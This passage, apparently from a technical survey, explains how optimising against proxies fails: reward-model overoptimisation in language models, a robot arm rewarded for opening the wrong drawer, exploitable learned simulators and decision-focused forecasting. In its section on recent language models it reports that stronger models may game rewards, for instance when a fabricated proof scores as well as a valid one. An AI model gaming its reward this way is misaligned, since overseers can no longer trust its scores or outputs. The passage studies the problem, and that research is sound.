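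The evidence for the best-of-*n* curve is unusually good. The researchers chose its form from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it predicted data they collected later, up to *n* = 60,000, well. The reinforcement-learning curve is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at the origin, so it cannot be right there, but the researchers kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

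When values and errors are normally distributed, the true value keeps rising as the search widens, so the ordinary optimiser's curse does not explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues show that the same holds for errors that are not normal, provided they are very small. They attribute most of β to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and long-tailed errors could also make the gold score fall.

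### Effects of size and data

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of parameter count. In reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted all sizes, and only β fell as the proxies grew. The position of the peak is exponential in α/β, so a modest fall in β can move it far. If that ratio rises from 3 to 4, the peak moves from d = 7.4 to d = 20.

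More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped, but going through the same comparisons four times did not.

The size of the optimised language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

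KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

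### Limits of the gold standard

The gold model and the proxies have the same architecture, so they may share errors, which comparing their scores would not reveal. The gold labels are also perfectly consistent, unlike those of human raters. Above all, the experiment cannot detect a gap between the gold score and what people want. In the riddle, the best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole that lets water in. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the experiment counts it as the better answer.

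The coefficients are therefore specific to this set-up. The rise and fall is more general and appears even in training methods without a separate reward model.

### Training directly on preferences

Direct alignment methods, of which Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known, train a language model on the preference pairs themselves. They start from the policy that maximises a reward *r* minus a KL penalty of strength λ, which is

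π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ),

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and π_ref the initial model. Solving for *r* shows that every policy implies a reward, λ log(π/π_ref), apart from a constant for each prompt. Training raises the implied reward of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summarising Reddit posts. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The models' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the best model often came after training on only a quarter of the data.

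Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-*n* curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but do not favour either of these last two formulas over the other.

Overoptimisation is surprising here because training never uses a reward model to score unfamiliar answers. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to a lack of constraint. The loss depends only on the difference between the two implied rewards in each pair, so training can lower it while making both answers less probable. The lost probability must go to other answers, for which the data may contain no judgements.

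The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, and the largest overoptimised much less. With IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a quadratic one, the largest model showed little or no overoptimisation. Model size mattered more here than policy size did in the gold-model experiment, perhaps because here a single network is both the policy and the implied reward model, so enlarging the policy also enlarges the reward model.

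### Recent language models and robots

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, expect the problem to worsen as models become more capable. They argue that a reward condenses many aspects of quality into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score, and that a stronger optimiser is more likely to find the easier way to a high score. The model-size comparisons above do not show this worsening, but they cover only a few models, all small by present standards.

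No overoptimisation appeared in one recent experiment. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems. The reward was the probability that the final answer was correct, as estimated by a 26-billion-parameter judge model that had no access to the reference answers. After 100 training steps, accuracy on 500 test problems had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%, close to the 76.9% from training with the answer key. Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points. The gap between the judge's probabilities and the actual share of correct answers stayed stable throughout training.

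These conditions were favourable because the judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, each answer was either right or wrong, and the run lasted only 100 steps. Every overoptimisation curve begins with a rise, so a run this short cannot show whether performance would later have fallen. The judge was also less reliable on hard problems. Where the initial model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 28% of being correct, but only 17% were. Training on those problems alone still improved the policy by 1.9 points. The researchers work for the company that built the judge, so a longer, independent run would be useful.

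True performance can also rise while a particular failure grows. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images whether a robot has carried out an instruction. As a control, they trained the same initial policy on the simulator's record of task completion.

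| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer opened, task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Change after training on Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Change after training on true completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

A second reward model, Robometer, had a similar effect. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion.

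The success rate improved, but it counts all failures alike, and an owner may mind the arm opening the wrong drawer more than doing nothing. If opening the wrong drawer does as much harm as opening the right one does good, the two changes under Robometer roughly cancel out.

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty explains the result, because it multiplies the initial probability of each outcome by the exponential of its score. Suppose Robometer gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same score, high enough above that of other failures to give them 2.7 times the weight. Successes would then rise from 17% to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to about 25%, while failures in which the arm achieves little would become less common.

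A standard accuracy check hardly reveals this. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The average was high because most failures were easy to tell from successes. Luo and colleagues turned the explanation into the rule that an outcome becomes more common if it outscores the outcomes it can replace. Before training on a second task, stacking a cube, they used the rule to predict which of three arrangements would cause trouble. In that arrangement, training raised the share of runs in which the robot stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. In the other two, training removed the error.

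### Offline model-based optimisation

An engineer who designs a protein or a material may have only the results of past experiments, whereas a simulated robot can be run repeatedly. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines the engineer's task as finding a design that maximises the true function *f*, given *N* designs x_i with measured values y_i. She can make no new measurements until she has chosen her final candidates.

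The basic method is gradient ascent on a surrogate:

1. Fit a surrogate g to the data, usually a neural network, by minimising the mean squared error (1/N) Σ (g(x_i) − y_i)².
2. Choose a starting design x_0, for instance the best one in the data.
3. Compute the gradient ∇g(x_t), the direction in which the predicted value rises fastest.
4. Take a step in that direction, x_(t+1) = x_t + η∇g(x_t), where η sets the length of the step. If the result is not an allowed design, move to the nearest one that is.
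5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times and return the last design.

With the umbrella shop's price model, gradient ascent from the highest recorded price, 12 euros, leaves the data on the first step. The gradient of predicted revenue is 100 − 4 × price, so with η = 0.1 the first step raises the price by 5.2 euros to 17.2. The second raises it to 20.3, and further steps approach 25.

When a design has many variables, the optimiser can leave the training data in many more directions. Past designs often vary along only a few combinations of the variables, so the data barely determine the surrogate's slope along the others. Gradient ascent moves in any direction where that slope happens to be steep.

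### Benchmark results

Researchers have developed many variants of this procedure, including some with surrogates designed to give low predictions far from the data. Most tests use Design-Bench, a collection of tasks in which a method sees only poorer designs while the evaluators can compute or look up the true value of any proposal. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven specialised methods, including its own. A score of 0 is the lowest value in the full dataset and 1 the highest.

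| Task | Best design in the training data | Range of the seven methods |
|---|---|---|
| Body of an ant-like robot | 0.565 | 0.715–0.958 |
| Body of a four-legged robot | 0.884 | 0.942–0.967 |
| Superconducting material | 0.400 | 0.444–0.514 |
| DNA sequence of length 8 | 0.439 | 0.811–0.988 |
| DNA sequence of length 10 | 0.467 | 0.611–0.686 |

Every method improved on the best recorded design in every task, so moving outside the data does not always lead to bad designs. However, the gains for the superconductor were small, and the scoring is generous. Each method proposes 128 designs and receives the true score of the best one, which can be excellent even if most of the others are worthless. A laboratory that can test 128 designs may do as well, but one that can build only a single bridge or robot needs to know how good the surrogate's first choice is.

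### What a fixed dataset must contain

A surrogate with low average error can still be useless for finding a good design. Suppose one of the roughly one million DNA sequences of length 10 binds strongly to a target and the rest do not bind at all. A surrogate that predicts no binding for any sequence is wrong about only one in a million, but its predictions are the same for every sequence, so they cannot help find the one that binds.

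This example would be hard even with experiments. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs about problems that are easy with experiments but cannot be solved reliably from a fixed dataset. One proof concerns a class of convex (bowl-shaped) functions with values between 0 and 1. A moderate number of random samples is enough to predict such a function well on average, and anyone who can query the function can find its minimum efficiently. Yet no method that has only the samples can guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum. The minimum's position depends on a hidden grouping of the variables, and the samples very probably do not reveal the part that matters.

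Qian and colleagues then prove that accuracy in the right places is enough in three settings. They require the surrogate to be accurate only at the points where the optimiser consults it. For gradient descent on a convex function, let ζ be the largest error in the surrogate's gradient along the path, *G* a bound on the true gradient, *D* the diameter of the search space and *T* the number of steps. With a suitable step length, the true value of the average point on the path exceeds the minimum by at most

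(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD.

More steps shrink the first term but not the second, which comes from the error in the surrogate's gradient. A convex function lies above its tangents, so the true gradient at any point limits how far the function's value there is above its minimum. Replacing the true gradient with the surrogate's changes this limit by at most the gradient error times the distance to the minimiser, and this product is at most ζD.

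Another setting is choosing *k* items one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most value. Each item adds less value as more items are chosen, which is roughly true of sites for weather stations. With ten items and exact values, this method guarantees 65% of the best possible total. Under Qian and colleagues' formula, an error of up to 1% in each value the optimiser consults lowers the guarantee to 59%, and an error of up to 10% lowers it to 30%.

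A dataset therefore only has to determine the surrogate along a path from the starting point to a good design, rather than across the whole space. It can do this by including records near the path or by being combined with correct assumptions about the function's form. An engineer can't easily check in advance whether a dataset is sufficient, because the path depends on the fitted surrogate and the true values along it are unknown.

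### Ranking and average error

An optimiser only needs the surrogate to rank the best design first, so a surrogate with lower prediction error can still lead it to a worse design. Suppose there are 100 designs, the best worth 10. One surrogate predicts 99 of them exactly but predicts 11 for a design worth 1. Its mean squared error is 1, and the optimiser picks the design worth 1. Another surrogate overrates every design by 5. Its mean squared error is 25, but the optimiser picks the best design.

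Lyu and colleagues define a ranking error as the probability that the surrogate places a randomly chosen near-optimal design no higher than a randomly chosen worse one. If the true values of the two differ by at least γ, a wrong ranking requires an error of at least γ/2 in one of the two predictions. The probability of so large an error is at most 4/γ² times the mean squared error, so

ranking error ≤ (4/γ²)(MSE on near-optimal designs + MSE on the others).

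The bound is uninformative when γ is small. For example, with γ = 0.1 and a mean squared error of 0.01 in each group, it equals 8, but a probability is never more than 1. A surrogate trained on pairs of designs to predict which is better has a different bound, without the factor 1/γ². This bound depends on the ranking error in the training data, the complexity of the model, and the mismatch between the training pairs and the pairs that matter. It is smaller than the first bound when γ is small and these terms are moderate. This is a reason to train on rankings, although a smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller error.

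Ranking error is an average, so it can be low even when the surrogate misranks the design the optimiser picks. In the example with 100 designs, the first surrogate misranks the best design against only one of the 99 others, and the optimiser picks that one. Learning from comparisons does not solve this, since Gao's proxy reward models all learned that way and still led to overoptimisation. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found that, under two of their three methods, the implied reward's accuracy in classifying preference pairs had little or no relation to the quality of the summaries.

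The mismatch term depends on the dataset, and Lyu and colleagues show that their bound grows with the average distance from the near-optimal designs to the nearest training data. They reduce the mismatch by training mainly on pairs of one design from the top fifth of the data and one from the rest. In a test on the Branin function, a standard two-variable function with three equally good optima, they kept only the worst 60% of the points. A surrogate fitted by mean squared error flattened the landscape and missed one of the good regions, while theirs recovered all three. Their surrogate also had the lowest ranking error of the three they compared, but the error rose for all three as the comparison included designs further from the data.

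## Policies trained in learned simulators

A surrogate rates a design with a single prediction, but a learned simulator needs a whole chain of them to rate a policy. Training a policy in a simulator usually goes like this:

1. Start from a recorded state, or a short history of recorded states.
2. Let the policy choose an action.
3. Let the simulator predict the next state, and compute the reward for that step.
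4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from the predicted state until the trajectory reaches a fixed length.
5. Adjust the policy so that actions from high-reward trajectories become more probable, and begin again.

Researchers call these trajectories imagined because nothing in them after the starting point has happened.

### How one-step errors compound

Let e_t be the error in the simulated state after *t* steps. In a simple case, each step multiplies the existing error by a factor *a* and adds a new error of 0.01:

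e_(t+1) = a e_t + 0.01.

Suppose two learned simulators each add a new error of 0.01 at every step and multiply the error accumulated so far by *a*. With *a* = 0.9, old errors shrink and the total never exceeds 0.1. With *a* = 1.1, the total passes 0.1 at the eighth step and reaches 11.6 after 50. A one-step accuracy test gives the same result for both simulators because it always starts from the true state, where there is no accumulated error. In practice, the new error at each step also tends to grow as the predicted states drift away from the training data.

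### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds how much these errors can distort a policy's value, which is its expected total reward when a reward *t* steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to *h* = 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, *h* is also the highest possible value.

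Let δ be the simulator's largest one-step error over all states and actions. The measure of this error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to any event. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a tight form of the lemma that Lobel and Parr proved in 2024. For every policy, the simulated and true values differ by at most

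B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

When δ is small, this is roughly γδ/(1 − γ)², so the possible error grows with about the square of the horizon. Over a longer horizon, the simulator can make more mistakes, and each one affects more later rewards.

For example, suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright and nothing after a fall. In reality, the robot never falls with gait A and has a 1% chance of falling at each step with gait B. The simulator swaps these probabilities, so its one-step predictions are off by at most one percentage point, and δ = 0.01. The true value of always using gait A is *h* = 1/(1 − γ), but the simulated value is Σ (0.99γ)^t = 1/(1 − 0.99γ).

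| Discount factor | True value of gait A | Simulated value | Error as a share of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 91% |

The errors here equal the bound exactly, so no better bound is possible without further assumptions.

The lemma shows why the horizon matters, but it rarely gives a usable number for a real robot. δ is the largest error anywhere, including in states missing from the data, so recordings cannot establish it. Total variation distance also does not measure how close a wrong prediction is. If the true next state is certain, a simulator that predicts with certainty a position one millimetre away has the maximum error of 1.

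### Model exploitation and its inevitability

In the gait example, reality ranks gait A above gait B and the simulator ranks them the other way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes this reversal its definition of model exploitation. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π),

where J is the value of a policy. The definition concerns only the order of the two policies, so a simulator can be wrong about every value and still be safe in this sense.

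The paper proves that such a pair always exists under four conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the simulator and reality share the same rewards and discount factor.
- Neither the simulator nor reality gives all policies the same value.
- The simulator and reality do not rank all policies identically, counting ties.
- The set of policies contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in the action probabilities.

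The proof compares the gradients of the true and simulated values with respect to the action probabilities. If they point in different directions anywhere in the open subset, some small change in policy raises the true value and lowers the simulated one. The policies before and after that change are the required pair. Otherwise, the gradients point the same way throughout the subset. Each value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so this agreement extends to all policies. The true and simulated values then rank them in the same order, which the third condition rules out.

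The result is less surprising given that the third condition already assumes the rankings differ. They could differ by ordering some pair in opposite ways, or only by ties, where one ranking places two items equally and the other places one above the other. The theorem shows that at least one pair must be ordered in opposite ways.

Restricting training to good policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem also holds for the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best. It holds for the set of nearly deterministic policies too. It does not apply to a finite list, such as ten saved policies from which an engineer picks one. It also does not strictly apply to a neural network with fewer parameters than action probabilities to set, because the network cannot represent every small change in those probabilities.

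### The size of the reversals and the safe horizon

The theorem doesn't show how large the reversals are or how often training finds them. The two policies in a reversal might differ in value by a billionth, or be so unusual that no training run ever produces them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety, and introduces a relaxed definition: a simulator is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one has the higher value in the simulator and the other has the higher value in reality, each by more than ε.

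The simulation lemma rules this out when the horizon is short enough. The two margins add up to the simulator's combined error on the two policies, which is at most 2B, so they cannot both exceed B. Setting B equal to ε and solving for *h* gives the safe horizon:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. Reducing δ to 0.001 extends the horizon only to about 33 steps, because for small δ it grows with the square root of ε/δ. Beyond the safe horizon, reversals larger than ε are possible but not certain.

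An owner may care more about the loss from choosing the policy that scores highest in the simulator. By the same lemma, this loss is at most 2B, because the simulator can overestimate that policy's value by up to B and underestimate the best policy's value by up to B. At a horizon of 11 steps with δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 11. How close real simulators come to such worst cases is an empirical question.

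### An audit of a simulator for a walking robot

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) tested the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The simulator tracks 45 numbers that describe the robot's body and joints, and the policy sends 12 joint commands 50 times a second. The developers had released their code, one trained simulator and a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking.

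Singh rebuilt the neural network and checked that it matched the released code, including the gradients. Singh then trained new simulators on the recording and measured their accuracy on held-out episodes. Next, Singh trained policies inside 33 simulators and tested them in a hand-built physics model of the robot. For the main comparisons, Singh set the criteria for judging the results before running the tests.

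The first comparison was between two ways of training a simulator. In teacher forcing, every prediction starts from the true recorded state. In rollout training, the simulator predicts eight steps in a row from its own outputs, as it must in use.

| Steps ahead | Error with teacher forcing, relative to rollout training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 368 | 5.0 |

Teacher forcing gave more accurate predictions than rollout training one step ahead, but it had twice the error at 100 steps, the length of the imagined trajectories used in policy training. At 368 steps, rollout training was more accurate on all ten episodes.

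Singh traced the reversal to the factor *a* in the earlier equation by running two copies of each simulator from almost identical states and measuring whether they drifted apart. Simulators trained to predict one step amplified small differences at a rate equivalent to 3.4 times over two seconds. Those trained on eight steps shrank the differences to about 0.4 of their original size. But the released simulator also amplified small differences and still predicted well, so damping errors is not essential. Its far larger training set may explain why it predicted well.

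The released simulator has five output heads, which act as an ensemble. At 100 steps, their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal distribution. The disagreement therefore showed which predictions were worse but greatly underestimated the size of their errors.

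This is partly because the heads share most of their network and start each step from their average prediction, so their predictions cannot drift apart. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. The correlation of 0.90 also somewhat overstates how well disagreement tracks error, since both tend to grow along a trajectory. Among predictions at the same depth in the same trajectory, the correlation was 0.42. The released simulator may also have been trained on these episodes.

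### Training data without a fall

The recording contains one trotting gait and no falls. Singh trained policies in three simulators rebuilt from it, and these policies had imagined rewards about twice as high as that of a policy trained in the released simulator. In the physics model, all three policies fell in every episode, while the policy from the released simulator fell in 10% of episodes.

The rebuilt simulators had no examples of falls to learn from, and at most 0.2% of episodes inside them ended in one. The failed policies' states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the data as those of the developers' own policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released simulator.

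These policies exploited their simulators in the ordinary sense, since they performed well inside them and badly outside. The formal definition of exploitation requires a single simulator to rank two policies in the wrong order. The rewards do not show this because they come from different simulators.

### Better predictors that gave worse policies

Singh next trained simulators on six million transitions from the physics model, including noisy and random motion. The best one predicted more accurately than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet the developers' policy, which never fell inside the released simulator, fell in 39% of episodes inside this one. Policies that Singh trained in a less-trained version did not walk. This is weak evidence against learning from more data, because the training used only about a tenth of the transitions and scaled the variables badly.

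In a cleaner test, Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released simulator on data from the physics model, varying the amount and type of fine-tuning. All 18 had lower errors than the original at one and eight steps, but policies trained in 13 of them mostly fell or failed to follow commands. At the original learning rate, 20 updates were enough to cause these failures.

Only two of the 18 copies were more accurate at 100 steps, so most were better predictors only over short distances. This makes the result less paradoxical but doesn't fully explain it. Across the 19 simulators, the rank correlation between accuracy at 100 steps and walking was 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.65. That interval is too wide to show whether accuracy at that distance matters.

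Singh offers some possible explanations without claiming to know the cause. One is that accuracy tests replay recorded commands, while a policy in training issues its own commands and may leave the recorded paths.

The uncertainty penalty may also explain the failure to walk. Training subtracts this penalty from the reward in proportion to the disagreement among the heads. While the developers' policy walked, disagreement averaged 0.46 in the released simulator and between 1.08 and 2.04 in the simulators trained from scratch. With the same penalty weight, the penalty for walking could therefore exceed the reward. In one of the simulators trained from scratch, the policy learned to end each imagined episode almost immediately. Disagreement also rose in most of the fine-tuned copies. Singh did not test whether adjusting the penalty would restore walking.

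The most useful check was to run the developers' policy in each simulator before training a new policy there. The policy's performance and the heads' disagreement while it walked both ranked the 19 simulators well, with rank correlations of about 0.8. The errors at one and eight steps ranked them partly in reverse. This check requires a policy that already works, and it may only measure how far each copy has moved from the released simulator.

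The audit has one author, and no independent group has reproduced it. It covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and involved no hardware. The developers' policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the hand-built physics model, so the model is at least realistic enough for a good policy to walk in it. But a different simulator produced the recording, and some failures may come from that difference. The policies also had little training, and even the best group in the main tests fell in at least about a third of episodes. The audit shows that short-range accuracy can be a misleading guide, but it does not measure how often learned simulators fail in general.

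### Policies that worked on real robots

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator that predicts video instead of joint positions. The researchers started with a policy, trained on human demonstrations, that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They improved it in predicted videos of up to 40 steps, with GPT-4o judging whether each attempt succeeded. They tested it on a real robot arm, with 50 trials per task, and compared it with a policy trained in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator.

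| Task | Demonstrations only | Hand-built simulator | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The learned simulator gave the best policy on three tasks and no improvement on the fourth. It was not trained on these tasks, whereas the hand-built simulator included copies of them. The two simulators also used different reward schemes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of prediction quality. Sharma and colleagues found that policies transferred despite visible flaws in the imagined videos. This fits the definition of exploitation, under which a simulator can be inaccurate and still rank policies correctly. Sharma and colleagues also note that the starting image must be close to the simulator's training data.

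In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reported a second success, training one policy for six tasks on real robot arms. They first ran the initial policy 120 times per task to collect data for the simulator, then trained the policy entirely inside it. The success rate rose on every task, and the average rose from 39.2% to 55.8%. Each task was tested only 20 times, so the average gain is more reliable than the gains on single tasks.

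Some studies also check whether a simulator ranks policies correctly. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between success in their simulator and on the real robot, over only six combinations of task and policy. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between success in a learned simulator and in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator. These results support using learned simulators to compare existing policies. They are weaker evidence about training, because a policy trained in a simulator has had the chance to find the simulator's errors. Zhou and colleagues compared policies that had not yet been trained in their simulator. The correlation can also be high when a simulator has a constant bias, such as doubling every success rate.

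### Differences between the successes and the failures

One difference is that Zhou and colleagues collected their simulator's training data by running a policy that succeeded less than half the time in the final tests. Their data therefore very probably included many failures, while the data for Singh's rebuilt simulators included none. Zhou and colleagues then improved that same policy in the simulator, so its first simulated trajectories resembled the recordings.

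The policies also had different starting points. Both robot-arm projects improved policies that had already learned from demonstrations, whereas Singh's policies had to learn to walk inside the simulator. A policy that starts with some skill needs to change less, so it is less likely to move outside the data. Mistakes may also matter less in the robot-arm tasks, because an arm can often try again after a small mistake, while a walking robot may fall.

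Long imagined trajectories caused problems even in the successful work. Zhou and colleagues studied a phone-packaging task with four stages and about 700 steps. When their simulator ran from the start of the task, objects drifted or disappeared, and it increasingly overestimated success in later stages. The researchers therefore tried starting imagined trajectories from recorded states at the beginning of each stage. They tested every resulting policy on the whole task, with 20 trials each.

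| Training method | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 30% |
| Imagined from the beginning, one reward for the whole task | 50% |
| Imagined from the beginning, a reward for each stage | 55% |
| Imagined by stage, later stages less often | 20% |
| Imagined by stage, all stages equally often | 75% |

The last two methods used the same simulator and rewards, and differed only in how often training started from each stage. One produced the best policy (75%) and the other the worst (20%), which failed mainly in the final stage. With so few trials, the advantage of 75% over 55% could be chance, but the difference between 75% and 20% is too large for that. The stages averaged about 175 steps, more than the 100 in Singh's policy training, so shorter trajectories alone cannot explain why these policies worked and Singh's did not.

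The way a policy explores can matter too. In two tasks in RoboTwin, another physics simulator, Zhou and colleagues randomly varied the policy's actions during training in two ways. Varying each action independently produced jerky movements, while applying the same variation to a short sequence of actions kept them smooth. With smooth variation, success from random starting positions rose from 71% to 92% on one task and from 73% to 94% on the other, compared with only 74% and 86% after training with independent variation. They attribute part of the difference to the learned simulator's worse predictions for jerky movements. But smooth variation also explores a wider area, which could help in any simulator.

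## Decisions built on forecasts

A learned simulator predicts the consequences of a policy's own actions. Other models forecast things the decision-maker does not control, such as demand or travel time. For these models, the main danger is external shift, at least until people begin to react to the forecasts.

### From forecast error to decision loss

Suppose the umbrella shop forecasts tomorrow's demand as normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. Each umbrella that a customer wants and the shop lacks costs 9 euros in lost profit, and each unsold umbrella costs 1 euro. One more umbrella is worth ordering as long as 9 times the chance that it sells exceeds the chance that it doesn't. The two sides are equal when demand has a 90% chance of staying below the order, so the best order is 100 + 1.28 × 10, or about 113. For an order *q* and mean demand *m*, the expected cost is

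(q − m) + 10 E[max(D − q, 0)],

where D is demand. At the best order, this comes to 12.8 + 4.7, or about 17.5 euros. The table shows what happens if the shop keeps ordering the same number (112.8 before rounding) after mean demand has moved.

| True mean demand | Cost of the old order | Cost of the best order | Loss from the wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32.8 | 17.5 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 0 |
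| 120 | 78.5 | 17.5 | 61.0 |

A forecast error of 20 umbrellas costs four times as much when demand rises as when it falls. A forecast can also raise costs even if its mean is right. If mean demand stays at 100 and the standard deviation doubles to 20, the old order costs about 44 euros, while the best order, about 126 umbrellas, would cost 35.

### Training a forecast on its decisions

The shop's procedure is an example of predict-then-optimise, which means forecasting the unknown quantities and then choosing the decision that would be best if the forecast were correct. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, sets out the standard version. The costs *c* are unknown, and the decision *w* must satisfy known constraints. The planner predicts ĉ and takes the decision w*(ĉ) that minimises ĉ·w. The decision loss, or regret, is

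c·w*(ĉ) − c·w*(c),

the true cost of that decision minus the lowest cost possible with full knowledge. Here the cost is linear in the unknown quantities, so the correct mean of *c*, given what the planner knows, leads to the best decision. The shop needs more than the mean because its cost has a kink where demand equals the order.

Even with linear costs, a more accurate forecast can give worse decisions. In Liu's example, a driver chooses between a road that always costs 1 and another whose cost depends on a single feature, such as the weather. The right choice depends only on whether the second road's expected cost is above or below 1, and that cost crosses 1 when the feature is near 1. A least-squares fit puts the crossing at 4, so the driver takes the wrong road whenever the feature is between the true crossing and 4. Another fit has much larger errors overall but puts the crossing in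 the right place, so its decisions are nearly optimal.

Decision-focused learning trains the forecasting model on the decision loss. This is hard to do by gradient descent because a small change in predicted costs usually leaves the best decision unchanged, so the gradient is zero. At the few points where the decision jumps, the gradient is undefined. Most methods therefore replace the decision loss with a smoother function. SPO+, for instance, minimises a convex upper bound on the regret.

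According to Liu, this kind of training can beat ordinary training when the model is too simple to express the true relation, because it uses the model's limited capacity to reduce the errors that affect the decision. When the model family can express the true relation, this training can learn more slowly than ordinary training. Many different forecasts lead to the same decision and so have the same decision loss, which leaves much of the information in the data unused.

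That indifference also makes the forecast fragile when the options change. Suppose road A costs 10 and road B costs 12. A model that predicts 20 for A and 30 for B has no decision loss, because it ranks A first. A second model that predicts 12.5 and 11.5 is far more accurate but picks B, at a loss of 2. If road A closes and the alternative to B is a train that costs 15, the first model picks the train and loses 3, while the second picks B and loses nothing.

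### Constraints that change after training

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, trained forecasting models under one set of constraints and tested them under another, while the relation between features and costs stayed the same. There was no covariate, label or concept shift, so a test of forecast accuracy would have shown no problem.

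One task was to find the lowest-cost path across a grid of 25 junctions, using a linear model to predict the cost of each of the 40 links. The true costs were a polynomial function of the features, and a linear model fitted them badly at degree 8. The researchers trained the models on trips between two opposite corners and tested them on trips between the other two. The table gives regret at degree 8 as a percentage of the lowest possible cost.

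| Training method | Original direction | New direction |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.4 | 14.0 |
| SPO+ | 4.4 | 43.4 |
| PFYL | 5.2 | 32.3 |
| DBB | 14.8 | 31.1 |
| LAVA | 6.2 | 123.4 |
| PEAR | 4.2 | 21.4 |

All the methods except squared error are decision-focused, and PEAR is Lee and colleagues' own. Squared error was the worst method in the original direction and the best in the new one. Lee and colleagues suggest that the other methods had partly memorised good paths instead of learning the cost of each link. At degree 2, where a linear model is nearly adequate, decision-focused training improved little on squared error in the original direction, where the best methods had a regret of 0.10% and squared error had 0.14%. In the new direction, LAVA's regret rose to 17%, while squared error's stayed at 0.14%.

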